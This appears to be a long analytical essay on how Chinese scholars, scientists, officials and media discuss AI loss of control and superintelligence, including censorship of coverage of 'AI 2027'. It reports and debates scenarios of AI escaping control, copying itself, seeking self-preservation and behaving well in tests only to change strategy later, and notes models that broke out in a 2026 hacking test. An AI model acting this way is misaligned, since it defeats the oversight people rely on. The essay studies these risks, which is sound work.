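In an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, starts from dangers that neither country can manage alone. Xiao singles out AI-assisted cyberattacks and the possibility that AI will help small groups misuse biology. Xiao also sees danger in mistrust, because as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may not be able to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Xiao therefore wants more expert talks, joint work on safety testing and better communication about accidents, and argues that the American habit of treating AI as a race makes all three harder.

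Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, lists loss of control over advanced AI systems among the technical risks that the two countries share, and suggests that they should think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". Sun says the two governments could ask Britain, France and Russia to endorse human control over nuclear weapons, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

The best objection comes from *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, which their colleague Dong (2025) published in China Daily nine months earlier. Dong asks why countries that agree on a threat to human survival go straight back to competing, and answers that defining the risk has itself become part of the competition. American talk of "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, where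 they have regulatory experience. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Companies likewise promote safety tests that suit their own methods.

Dong includes China in this criticism, which is unusual in an article for a state newspaper. The argument makes a shared list of risks much weaker evidence of shared fear than Xiao suggests. It does not show that the dangers are imaginary, and Dong still wants technical safeguards and cooperation. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi raises a similar doubt about shared risks, warning that recognising them will not by itself stop two suspicious countries from provoking each other. Xiao does not really answer this, and asks Washington to change its mindset without asking Beijing for a comparable change.

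Cai expects less but recommends much the same work, including shared methods for testing whether AI agents depart from human objectives. Cai said this to a popular Chinese news site, so Chinese scholars make the case for cooperation on safety to Chinese readers as well as to Americans.

### How AI became a security matter

Security scholars call it "securitization" when leaders turn an issue into a security threat, usually to justify unusual measures. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government has done this with AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness and the security of the regime made such language persuasive, and tension with other great powers encouraged it. Zeng adds that security language may convince people at home but push China towards an inward-looking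 technological nationalism that harms its AI industry and its hopes of leading the field.

On this account, the language of threat can be both sincere and useful. It may also spread because anyone who wants central government money has a motive to adopt it, as some contributors to the military journals did. Huang and Yao similarly present an alarming survey of threats in their essay, then request tax breaks, research money and recruitment programmes. This motive makes the number of alarming articles a poor measure of how afraid people are, though it does not make their fears false.

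*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025) describes how the chatbot's success made Chinese officials anxious about falling behind and about threats to ideology and the regime. In this account, they responded by regulating generative AI and developing their own, and DeepSeek's success then changed the competition again. Each country treats the other's progress as a threat, even if neither intended one. Huang and Yao wrote after ChatGPT's success but before DeepSeek's, and Di wrote after both, which may explain much of the difference in their confidence.

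### What scholars can show about policy

Some of these writers are close to government. Di has frequent exchanges with officials at the Foreign Ministry, the industry ministry and the state planning agency, according to the biography printed with his essay. The Tsinghua centre does research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Su and Jia had a grant from the National Social Science Fund, which is a much weaker sign of closeness because the fund pays for a great deal of ordinary academic work. Such ties show that officials want to hear these writers' views, but not whether they act on them.

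Two proposals by scholars were followed by similar government policies, but neither case shows that the scholars influenced policy. Huang and Yao wanted China to lead an international organisation on large models, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had been building digital networks in poorer countries for years, however, so Huang and Yao may only have extended an existing policy to AI. Qi recommended communication about AI accidents in June 2026, and China and the United States agreed on a channel for it in September, but the American Treasury secretary said that the channel was Washington's idea. Creemers describes a standard pattern in which experts close to the Chinese state explain a technology, weigh its benefits and risks, and then advise officials based on existing goals. Scholars who follow this pattern will often seem to have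 predicted policy because their advice starts from goals the government already has.

The scholars' writings are more useful for learning the reasons that officials leave out. Xi presents China's AI training programmes and shared technology as help for developing countries. Di describes a similar policy as "land-grabbing" and recommends using diplomatic pressure to carry it out. He cannot speak for Xi, but he shows that an expert with access to several ministries considers this a respectable argument to make to Chinese readers.

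Chinese scholars can publish a fairly wide range of views. Di predicts that AI will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, and that governments will give most to the groups that frighten them most. He says the gap between the people who control AI and the people it controls will reveal whether a country's socialism is genuine. He even leaves open whether free expression or control from above will suit the new era better. Dong describes China's position on safety as a strategic narrative, and Cai lists China's weaknesses. But none of these scholars blames Beijing for the rivalry or proposes a limit on how capable Chinese models may become. They may all sincerely reject both ideas, or they may know that either would be hard to publish.

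Foreigners can also hear from Chinese experts at unofficial meetings, known as Track 2 dialogues. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology, which is worthwhile work because *anquan* is ambiguous. According to Xiao and colleagues, Track 2 meetings have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and many experts from the two countries have similar concerns. Qi says that the meetings have had "tangible policy impact", but does not identify a decision that they changed.

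People who think such talks pointless are less likely to attend, so the participants are not a random sample of Chinese opinion. The agenda is also an incomplete guide to Chinese fears. The meetings give a good deal of attention to machines that escape control, but Dong, who has observed the dialogues for years, writes that disinformation has barely entered them and usually comes up elsewhere as an accusation. Yet three months later, Chen Yixin put faked media and political rumours first in his list of threats.

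## AI scientists and philosophers on losing control

Several of China's senior AI scientists think advanced AI could be dangerous whoever builds it. Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen discuss loss of control as a problem with AI systems themselves, whereas scholars of international relations mostly raise it as a subject for talks with Washington. A newsletter essay, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, compares the scientists' statements over the years. They made most of these statements in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to reassure foreigners.

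### Huang, Zhang and Zhou

Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed nonprofit that developed some of China's first large language models. Zhou directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also state-backed, and previously spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Zhang, a founder of the field in China, helped set up Tsinghua University's AI group in 1978 and is dean of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a commercial reason to emphasise their faults.

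Huang is the most confident that engineers can build a machine more intelligent than people. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. Zhang discusses what would follow if machines overtook people, but he thinks today's methods are flawed. He says the first generation of AI, which used hand-written rules, was too rigid, and the present generation, which learns from data, is hard to explain or control. He wants a third generation that combines the two. Zhou and his colleagues assume in their planning that laboratories will build AGI in stages. Chinese media also quote sceptics such as Wang Jin, a vice dean at Soochow University, who told Global Times that AI lacks consciousness and emotion and cannot soon match humanity's collective intelligence.

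Huang's forecasts seem inconsistent because he uses different definitions. In 2024 he still thought AI that could do anything people can do, and far faster, was about 20 years away. But in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a translated interview from early 2026, he says that AGI already exists "to a certain extent". By AGI he now means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks. He says a stricter definition would require self-awareness, which he considers unachieved or at least an open question.

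Zhang's sense of urgency comes from problems that already exist. He told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that scientists had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control" of very crude ones. He was talking about neural networks that nobody could reliably steer, and about harms such as deepfake fraud. At the time he dismissed the idea that people might use AI to create weapons.

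The three disagree most about whether people can stay in control. Zhang sees a conflict in the goal itself, because an intelligent machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" and so cannot obey completely. Huang and six co-authors had asked for nearly the opposite in an early Chinese paper on AGI, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They traced the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They concluded that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. They also warned that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default, five years before *Qiushi* printed a similar warning.

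The paper is muddled in places. According to the newsletter essay, the paper uses "consciousness" to mean both an ability to learn efficiently and a tendency to evade human control. But it clearly makes the important argument that a very capable system could change its strategy to suit its situation, so good behaviour in early tests would not show that it was reliable.

Huang has since become more relaxed about building systems that nobody understands. In 2021 he and his co-authors treated explaining models as a foundation of safety, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was saying that the right response to risk was to speed up work on defences, which he compared to building stronger shields instead of blunting a spear for being too sharp. In the 2026 interview he said he used to think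 that understanding had to come first, but no longer did, because the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature.

Neither comparison works well for loss of control. A shield helps against a hostile person with a spear, but an AI that has escaped control might get around the shield or take it over. Inventors who crash an aeroplane can build another, but the catastrophe that Huang and his co-authors described might allow no second attempt.

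Zhou thinks people can keep control if safety research keeps up. He is the senior author of *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The paper also ranks safety methods on a ladder with three rungs. On the lowest, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour; on the middle, people can inspect the system and intervene; and on the highest, the system examines its own actions and its understanding of human values. Zhou and his co-authors thought OpenAI's o1 model had already partly reached the highest rung.

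The 45-degree rule is a memorable way to say that safety has fallen behind capability. But a laboratory can't use it to decide when to stop, because capability and safety have no common unit, and anyone can change the angle by changing the scale on either axis. Some of the methods on the ladder, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are still research goals.

The best evidence of serious concern nevertheless comes from Zhou's institution, the Shanghai laboratory, which does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang has called for devoting as much effort to risks as to development, but BAAI has not produced much safety research. Zhou's colleagues also have some access to regulators. Wang Yingchun, a co-author of the 45-degree paper, explained the revised safety framework on the internet regulator's website.

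### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Other Chinese scientists have worked on these dangers with foreign colleagues. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), began the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023. After meetings in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the group met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the resulting statement in Chinese and English.

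The London statement is mainly about people misusing AI. The signatories expected that within a year, criminals and other non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states had previously had. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said that governments should recognise both as a common threat, and that the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

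The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would have to be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They wanted a legal compact to set these levels because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to the most capable models, check the identity of other users and watch for misuse. The signatories also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and limits on who could use the most dangerous biological capabilities.

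Some of these demands would disadvantage China. The signatories considered delays especially important for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. Chinese companies rely on open weights to win foreign users, so a binding delay would affect them more than companies that sell access to closed models.

Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, which says the trouble in hacking should serve as a warning of this and other future risks. Yao and Zhang Yaqin may still worry about it as much as they used to, but the group wanted governments to act within months, and hacking was the most urgent danger. Two governments that distrust each other may also find it easier to cooperate against terrorists and criminals than to discuss whose laboratory might lose control of its models. Chinese security scholars had chosen the same theme shortly before,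 in a March 2026 collection of essays from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The collection deals entirely with the misuse of AI by non-state actors and grew out of talks with foreign experts in Munich in February.

### Superintelligence as a break with the past

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, asks whether experience with ordinary AI is any guide to superintelligence. In the usual picture, AI climbs a ladder from narrow AI to general AI and then superintelligence, with rungs that include the programmable computer and machine learning. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, instead compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. The first crack is technological, as AI turns from a tool into an agent. The second is philosophical and appears when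 a machine becomes something that knows, as well as something that people know about. The third is ontological and concerns what kinds of beings exist and how people live among them.

If Yang is right, a method that works on today's models may fail on a superintelligent one, and Zhou's 45-degree line may not hold all the way to superintelligence. But Yang's cracks are conceptual. Engineers might still reach superintelligence by small steps, even if a philosopher could reasonably call the result a new kind of being. Safety researchers need to know whether a system's behaviour can change suddenly, which they cannot learn from a classification of beings.

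Some Chinese scholars dismiss superintelligence as new industry rhetoric or entertainment. Yang (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, grants that media stories about superintelligence can do harm, but argues that dwelling on them distracts from its philosophical importance. Yang also suggests that superintelligence might solve some ontological problems, so fear is not the only reason for Yang's interest in it.

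Yang also led the team behind a longer report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) released it at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke there. Yang, Chen and colleagues reject the view that AI is a tool, which the Party's theoretical journals had defended that summer. They consider this view short-sighted because it hides dangers that ordinary tools do not have. They describe superintelligence as having first-person experience, a wish to preserve itself and the ability to act autonomously.

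They call the resulting danger "spherical risk", borrowing from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who thinks people always live inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of a couple to the sphere of a nation. They argue that AI creates new shared spaces that change how people think and feel, so it makes little sense to treat the danger as an outside event with a probability and a severity. Their main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide. His father has sued Google.

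The example supports their point about relationships, but it weakens their claim that superintelligence brings a new type of risk, because Gemini in 2025 was not superintelligent. If an ordinary chatbot can already create a spherical risk, the danger seems continuous with the risks of present AI.

Yang and colleagues propose an ethical contract between people and machines. An "Ethicist AI" would watch for moral friction and suspend any conflict it could not settle, and people would then deliberate and decide. But they observe that a state may abandon a contract it made out of necessity once it is strong enough to do without it. They want a "positive" contract based on the pursuit of a good life, but a superintelligent system might have no more reason to keep that one.

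The Chinese edition also includes a chart that sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation. Yang and colleagues place "value alignment" beside privacy, among problems that engineers can solve and that will not cause a social crisis. This is surprising in a report on superintelligence, since many researchers fear that people would lose control of AI through failed alignment.

*The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Cugurullo, 2026), a Marxist critique published in China, calls it a myth that AI is escaping human control. Federico Cugurullo is an Italian geographer at Trinity College Dublin, and a doctoral student at a Chinese school of Marxism translated his article for Jishou University's journal. He argues that a few powerful people and organisations control AI's development through undemocratic decisions, and that talk of autonomous machines hides this. He wants citizens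 to be able to steer AI or prevent its development from the start.

Cugurullo is right to ask who makes the decisions, but his two claims are compatible. A small group can monopolise the decision to build a system and then fail to control it. OpenAI alone decided how to run its hacking test in July 2026, and its models still broke out. Yang and colleagues combine the two worries when they compare superintelligence in the hands of multinational technology companies to Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign. The translation shows what a Chinese editor thought worth printing, but little about what Chinese Marxists believe. Its case for public participation applies to governments as well as companies.

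### Searching for 失控

These authors use such different vocabularies that outsiders cannot easily count how many of them fear losing control. In an entry on the standard term, 失控 (*shikong*), in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military law specialist Li Qiang (not the premier) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. The glossary comes from the centre's talks with the Brookings Institution. According to Part I (2025), the participants proposed 20 terms in February 2025 and exchanged definitions of nine.

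Li proposes that loss of control happens when an AI system does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The second condition is close to the strict sense of *shikong*, but the first is much broader. It includes a chatbot that invents a legal case, because the chatbot has failed to do what its user intended, even though the user can still stop it.

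Li also quotes two passages from the government's 2025 safety framework. One describes an AI that suddenly becomes more intelligent, copies itself and competes with people for control. The other, under a heading about loss of control over knowledge and capabilities, describes terrorists using AI to learn how to make weapons, although in this case the AI does what its users want.

Li turns to international law for a more precise standard. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds or equips the group and helps plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. Li suggests applying both tests to AI. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the steps might then have overall control without effective control. This describes many uses of agents better than saying that people either have control or have lost it.

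The English term "loss of control" is not much clearer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control, and the mildest includes events that cause only some harm or inconvenience.

A search of Chinese titles and abstracts for 失控 ("loss of control") would not reliably show how many authors fear that AI will escape human control. It would miss many relevant texts, including an article by Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, on preparing for an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl. It would also return texts that argue AI will not escape human control.

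| Text | Subject | Result of searching for 失控 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | AGI with a consciousness that people cannot control | Missed, because the abstract has 不可控性 ("uncontrollability") |
| Weng, 2025 | A worst-case AI accident | Missed |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Superintelligence as a new kind of risk | Missed, because the abstract has 球状风险 ("spherical risk") |
| Cugurullo, 2026 | Why uncontrollable AI is a myth | Found |

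A full-text search for 失控 ("loss of control") would find the Fudan report, but partly because Yang and colleagues use the term at one point for accidents with AI as an ordinary tool. Adding 可控 ("controllable") would find the 2021 paper and many articles about chips. The paper came out of a project on "independent and controllable" AI, so a computer might even classify it as a text about foreign suppliers. A search for 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, would also miss the paper, because it uses 强人工智能 ("strong AI").

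Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Officials gave 失控 a prominent place in the 2025 framework, so authors who want to sound relevant to policy now have a reason to use the term. A sharp increase in its use since then could reflect this incentive more than any new fear. To find out, the researcher would have to read samples of both the articles the search found and those it missed, and judge what each author was worried about.

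### Where the United States comes in

These writers mostly leave out rivalry with the United States when they discuss how a machine might behave. It does not appear in Li's definitions or in Yang's account of the cracks in AI's development. In 2021, Huang and his co-authors mentioned an American commission on AI and national security, but as an example of how other countries were preparing. They complained that Chinese researchers cared too little about the security of AGI. Zhang Bo has repeatedly called for international cooperation, and the London signatories named both the United States and China as countries that should lead it.

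The rivalry becomes central when the subject is industry or national strategy. Wang Xingfu (2025), a Marxist philosopher at Fudan, begins a discussion of AI's risks with America's long domination of the technology and the shock DeepSeek gave American companies. The AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu argues that the race to general-purpose AI is a struggle to control the narrative even more than a technological competition. In CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a summary of an interview, Zhu urges China not to copy the American reliance on ever more data and computing power. The Fudan report falls between the two kinds of text. Yang and colleagues present superintelligence as a problem for all humanity, but say their work on AI ethics ultimately aims to help build a "science and technology power", a standard phrase for China's national goal.

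The scientists' warnings express no rivalry with the United States, which makes them more credible because they are hard to read as attempts to slow it down. The scientists may still care about the competition. The newsletter essay is about safety, so it would naturally leave out most of what they have said about American companies. They may also think foreign policy is for others to discuss.

The two debates overlap on whether to slow AI development, since anyone who proposes a pause has to consider what competitors would do. Huang once supported a pause but now calls for stronger shields. This change suits a country that is trying to catch up, because shields don't require anyone to stop developing AI, though he has not given competition as his reason.

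Chinese academics can also be suspicious when the proposal comes from an American company. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. CGAIG's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that the company had filed for a share listing only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The timing may be a reason to question Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct. A month later the same Fudan centre released the report in which Yang and colleagues treat superintelligence as an increasingly real problem.

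## Why texts naming a superintelligence threat have been scarce

Chinese scientists wrote about machines that might escape human control years before 2026, but the leadership and the Party press hardly ever named superintelligence as a threat until that year. Leaders could have been unworried, but censorship, secrecy, or a lack of thorough searching by foreigners could also explain why so few such texts were found.

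The reaction to an American forecast is the best direct evidence of what Chinese writers leave out. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, race to build superintelligence. Chinese spies steal an American model. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. The scenario also includes a possible coup against the Party and a democratic revolution, so it contains much that a Chinese censor would have objected to.

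### What Chinese writers cut from "AI 2027"

jeanne_ and eeeee, in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs for discussion of the scenario. (The names are the ones they use on the online forum LessWrong.) They concentrated on 4 to 7 April, the first days after publication, and used an AI research tool to look for anything they had missed. They then compared nine items with the English original.

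| Item | Treatment of China and the race | Views, where known |
|---|---|---|
| News article on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Removed from the timeline | Unknown |
| Discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | Debated openly, with many complaints of anti-China bias | 155,480 |
| Video summary on Bilibili, a video site | Mostly kept, without the protests against the Chinese government | 105 |
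| Excerpt from an interview, also on Bilibili | Absent | 844 |
| Weibo post from an account linked to Peking University | The race mentioned briefly | Unknown |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Discussed at length, including the theft of the American model | Unknown |
| Post on Juejin, labelled "science fiction" | Kept, including the theft and Taiwan | 24 |
| Post on Tencent News | Rivalry removed, except for a joke that China had already woken up | Unknown |
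| Post on Yumiok, a small blog | Absent | Unknown |

The news article is the most important item because it reached two mainstream sites. Its timeline omitted DeepCent, the theft and everything else about China, but kept the prediction that by December 2027 an AI would be consolidating power and people would have only months left to control their own future. According to its headline, ASI would take over the world and turn humans into "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The Paper is a state media outlet, so in April 2025 state media could publish a story about superintelligence seizing power, as long as China was not in it. The *People's Daily* printed its dialogue with Zeng Yi nine months later.

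The nine items do not show who made the cuts. jeanne_ and eeeee think the writers probably censored themselves to protect their accounts, but cannot rule out an editor, a publisher's guidelines or an official order. The Bilibili excerpt may not have been censored at all. It contains the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview, so it lacks the later sections on the race with China and on misalignment. jeanne_ and eeeee see an editorial preference in this, but whoever made the excerpt may simply have stopped after four sections.

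The "AI 2027" website stayed reachable in China without special software. jeanne_ and eeeee think the most likely reason is that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise crowds, and almost nobody was reading about the scenario apart from the Zhihu discussion. The study is very small and covers mainly four days. Several writers gave the report's length as 76 pages when it has 71, which suggests that they copied from one another and that the nine items represent fewer than nine independent decisions about what to leave out. Liu, the most frank of the bloggers, uses a foreign hosting service that China often blocks, and may not live in China.

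A larger study a year later found a similar pattern. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years, for AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent among sources on "AI 2027" and 18 percent among those on Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Amodei's essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, which may have made the rivalry harder to mention safely. One financial news service translated nearly all of the essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party. A recruitment company replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

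The fellow suggests that readers may have been more interested in technology than in geopolitics. That could explain why a short summary left out the rivalry, but it doesn't explain well why a nearly complete translation is missing one paragraph.

The audiences were also much larger than in the first study. Coverage of "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay probably had more than a million readers. AI Frontiers calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, and classifies 85 percent of the sources as neutral. A neutral summary shows that a subject is permitted and attracts readers, but not that its writer or anyone in government believes the forecast.

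Mentions of superintelligence were scarce in texts representing the Party, the government or the army, but not in the Chinese commercial press, even before 2026. In the larger study, the only state-affiliated coverage came from The Paper and one state-backed think tank.

### Seven explanations

At least seven explanations could account for the scarcity, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find if it is right |
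|---|---|
| Leaders do not believe in superintelligence | No official warnings, even in technical documents |
| Other threats rank higher | Warnings that come late in a list, and more of them after an accident |
| The subject appears under other words | Older official texts that describe the danger without using the term |
| Officials discuss it in internal reports | Policies that appear without any earlier public debate |
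| Officials avoid talk of a race because it invites export controls | Silence about China's own ambitions, but not about the danger |
| Authors censor themselves | Uneven cuts, and more candour on obscure sites |
| Outsiders search and translate too little | Old Chinese texts that keep coming to light |

The simplest explanation is disbelief, which many Chinese engineers seem to share. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, found that some researchers at leading Chinese labs consider an existential threat distant because their labs trail American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

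Engineers' opinions are weak evidence of what the leadership believes, though, and the government's own documents make complete disbelief unlikely. The internet regulator's 2025 safety framework warned of an AI that develops self-awareness and competes with people for control. Some officials evidently considered this possible enough to include in a document for Chinese developers, but individual leaders may still doubt it.

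The explanation that other threats rank higher fits more of the evidence. Chen Yixin did not include superintelligence among his six threats, and in July 2026 Xi left AI's dangers until the last of his six points for Chinese scientists. In an earlier essay in *China Cyberspace*, the science minister, Yin Hejun, called AI the largest variable in the competition between nations and wrote almost nothing about the dangers of the most advanced models. Beijing's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos shows the same priorities. According to Mint, the model alarmed officials, and they pushed Chinese companies to match it. A government mainly worried about where such models might lead would have had reason to hesitate before encouraging companies to build one.

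This explanation also predicts that warnings will increase after accidents. That is roughly what happened in 2026, when *Qiushi*'s website discussed loss of control soon after the July break-in. But the *People's Daily* dialogue appeared in January, before both Mythos and the break-in, in response to foreign scientists' petition against superintelligence. So the Chinese press can also take up the subject in response to arguments abroad.

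Differences in wording explain some of the scarcity. The 2017 plan mentioned "robot alienation", a 2021 paper discussed "strong AI", and Chinese writers still have no agreed definition of loss of control. A researcher who reads whole articles can recognize the topic without these terms, but RAND's review of military articles found little about uncontrolled AI under any name.

Counting uses of the word "superintelligence" became even less useful in September 2026, when Donald Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times, Trump wrote after meeting Xi that Xi "seemed to like" the name, and Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. A Chinese report that faithfully translates an American statement may now use the word for superintelligence even if it is about ordinary chatbots. A sudden rise in the word's use since September would therefore be poor evidence of a new fear.

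It is plausible that officials discuss superintelligence in internal reports that outsiders never see, but this explanation is the hardest to test. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor 2024), by a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, describes how decisions have moved to a smaller circle around Xi and to secretive bodies such as the National Security Commission. The academics and diplomats whom foreigners meet now know less about what the leaders think. But secret documents could explain any silence, so the explanation needs independent support. The 2026 texts count against its strongest form, because officials who considered the whole subject secret would probably not have let the *People's Daily* discuss it. Officials may still keep particular assessments secret, such as how close a Chinese laboratory is to building a dangerous system.

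Internal reports may not be frank either. Victor writes that Chinese civilian and military experts admit to American scholars that they censor themselves and hesitate to give senior officials bad news. If so, one reason some leaders do not believe in the danger could be that nobody has made the case to them forcefully.

A desire to avoid export controls would explain the silence about the race better than the silence about the threat. An official who said that superintelligence would decide the contest with the United States would give American hawks a much better argument for withholding more chips than one who said only that it was dangerous. The Party press fits this explanation, because its explicit warnings in 2026 discussed American laboratories or humanity in general and did not examine Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies fit it badly, because a government determined to hide a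 race would presumably have asked them to be quiet first, yet Tencent's chief AI scientist, for example, has publicly called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

### What Chinese authors can safely say

Self-censorship is well documented, but the forbidden subject seems to be harm that is already happening rather than superintelligence. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they want AI to drive economic growth. Censors have removed popular posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared people worried about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines. Angry drivers could organise around these complaints. Superintelligence may be a safer subject, because a machine that might take over the world in some future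 year gives nobody a reason to protest outside a government office.

Commercial media treated the subject as safe in 2026. In August, Sina Finance published a column by 余华莘 on human survival and advanced AI. The column describes superintelligence that escapes control as one of the most pressing threats to humanity, says that AGI will probably arrive before 2030, and explains how AI that improves itself could compress ten years of progress into one or less. It adds that safety measures lag seriously behind. The column relies on research from Oxford and on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", an essay that calls for a huge American programme to stay ahead of China. It describes the competition that Aschenbrenner predicts as "national-level" but doesn't name a nation. The article on "AI 2027" sixteen months earlier also kept the danger and left out the rivals.

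Then in September a Party newspaper's website carried the *Global Times* report of American warnings that AI could destroy humanity. That makes a general ban on the subject very unlikely. But the report was about Americans, so it does not show that a Chinese scientist could say the same about a Chinese laboratory.

Experts have the most freedom while the leadership has not settled on a position, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Sensible people avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages at officials' request, but their choice of subject within those limits reveals something about what they think. The essay adds that some experts may talk about AI safety out of vanity, to join a supposed global class of far-sighted thinkers, especially if they took up the subject recently and have done little work on it.

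Xi's remarks about loss of control in July 2026 do not seem to have narrowed writers' freedom to disagree about AI so far, even though they should have if that freedom depends on the absence of an official line. The Party's journals printed different views of AI in the following months, perhaps because Xi had asked for human control without saying what might threaten it.

jeanne_ and eeeee hoped to use censorship itself as a signal. If Beijing came to see AGI as an urgent matter of national security, they expected it to block foreign forecasts more consistently, make domestic discussion more uniform and issue official messages of its own. By late 2026 official messages had appeared, but discussion was not uniform, and as of May all four foreign essays in the larger study were still freely available. The three signs evidently don't have to appear together. A worried government might also want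 its engineers to read foreign warnings, in which case light censorship would be a sign of concern.

### Missing translations, databases and pages

Foreigners have also missed texts that were available. People who do not read Chinese sometimes assume that China has no discussion of AI risk, which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls "quite silly". The army newspaper's article on AGI had no complete English translation for more than a year. Machine translation does not fully solve the problem. Google Translate's version of Yin Hejun's essay mentions "universal AI" twice and "general AI" once, and a reader without Chinese cannot tell whether Yin used two terms or one, or whether either meant AGI.

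People keep finding old texts that name the threat, as we would expect if neglect explained the scarcity, but these are mostly articles by scientists and military officers. Neglect cannot explain why Xi's speeches and the State Council's plans don't mention superintelligence, because specialists translate them within days and many people then study every phrase.

Foreign access to Chinese scholarly articles became harder in 2023. The database CNKI holds an estimated 90 percent or more of the scholarly publications that appear in China. On 1 April that year, it cut foreign universities off from some of its resources, apparently on the orders of the security services, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The University of California's libraries heard that the cause was a government audit. Their notice, CDL's *Access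 Restored to CNKI Resources*, reports that the suspended databases began to return in mid-March 2024 and that the dissertation collection was complete again by April. But Victor notes that some national security journals remained closed to foreigners, and those journals are among the most likely places to find an article on superintelligence as a threat.

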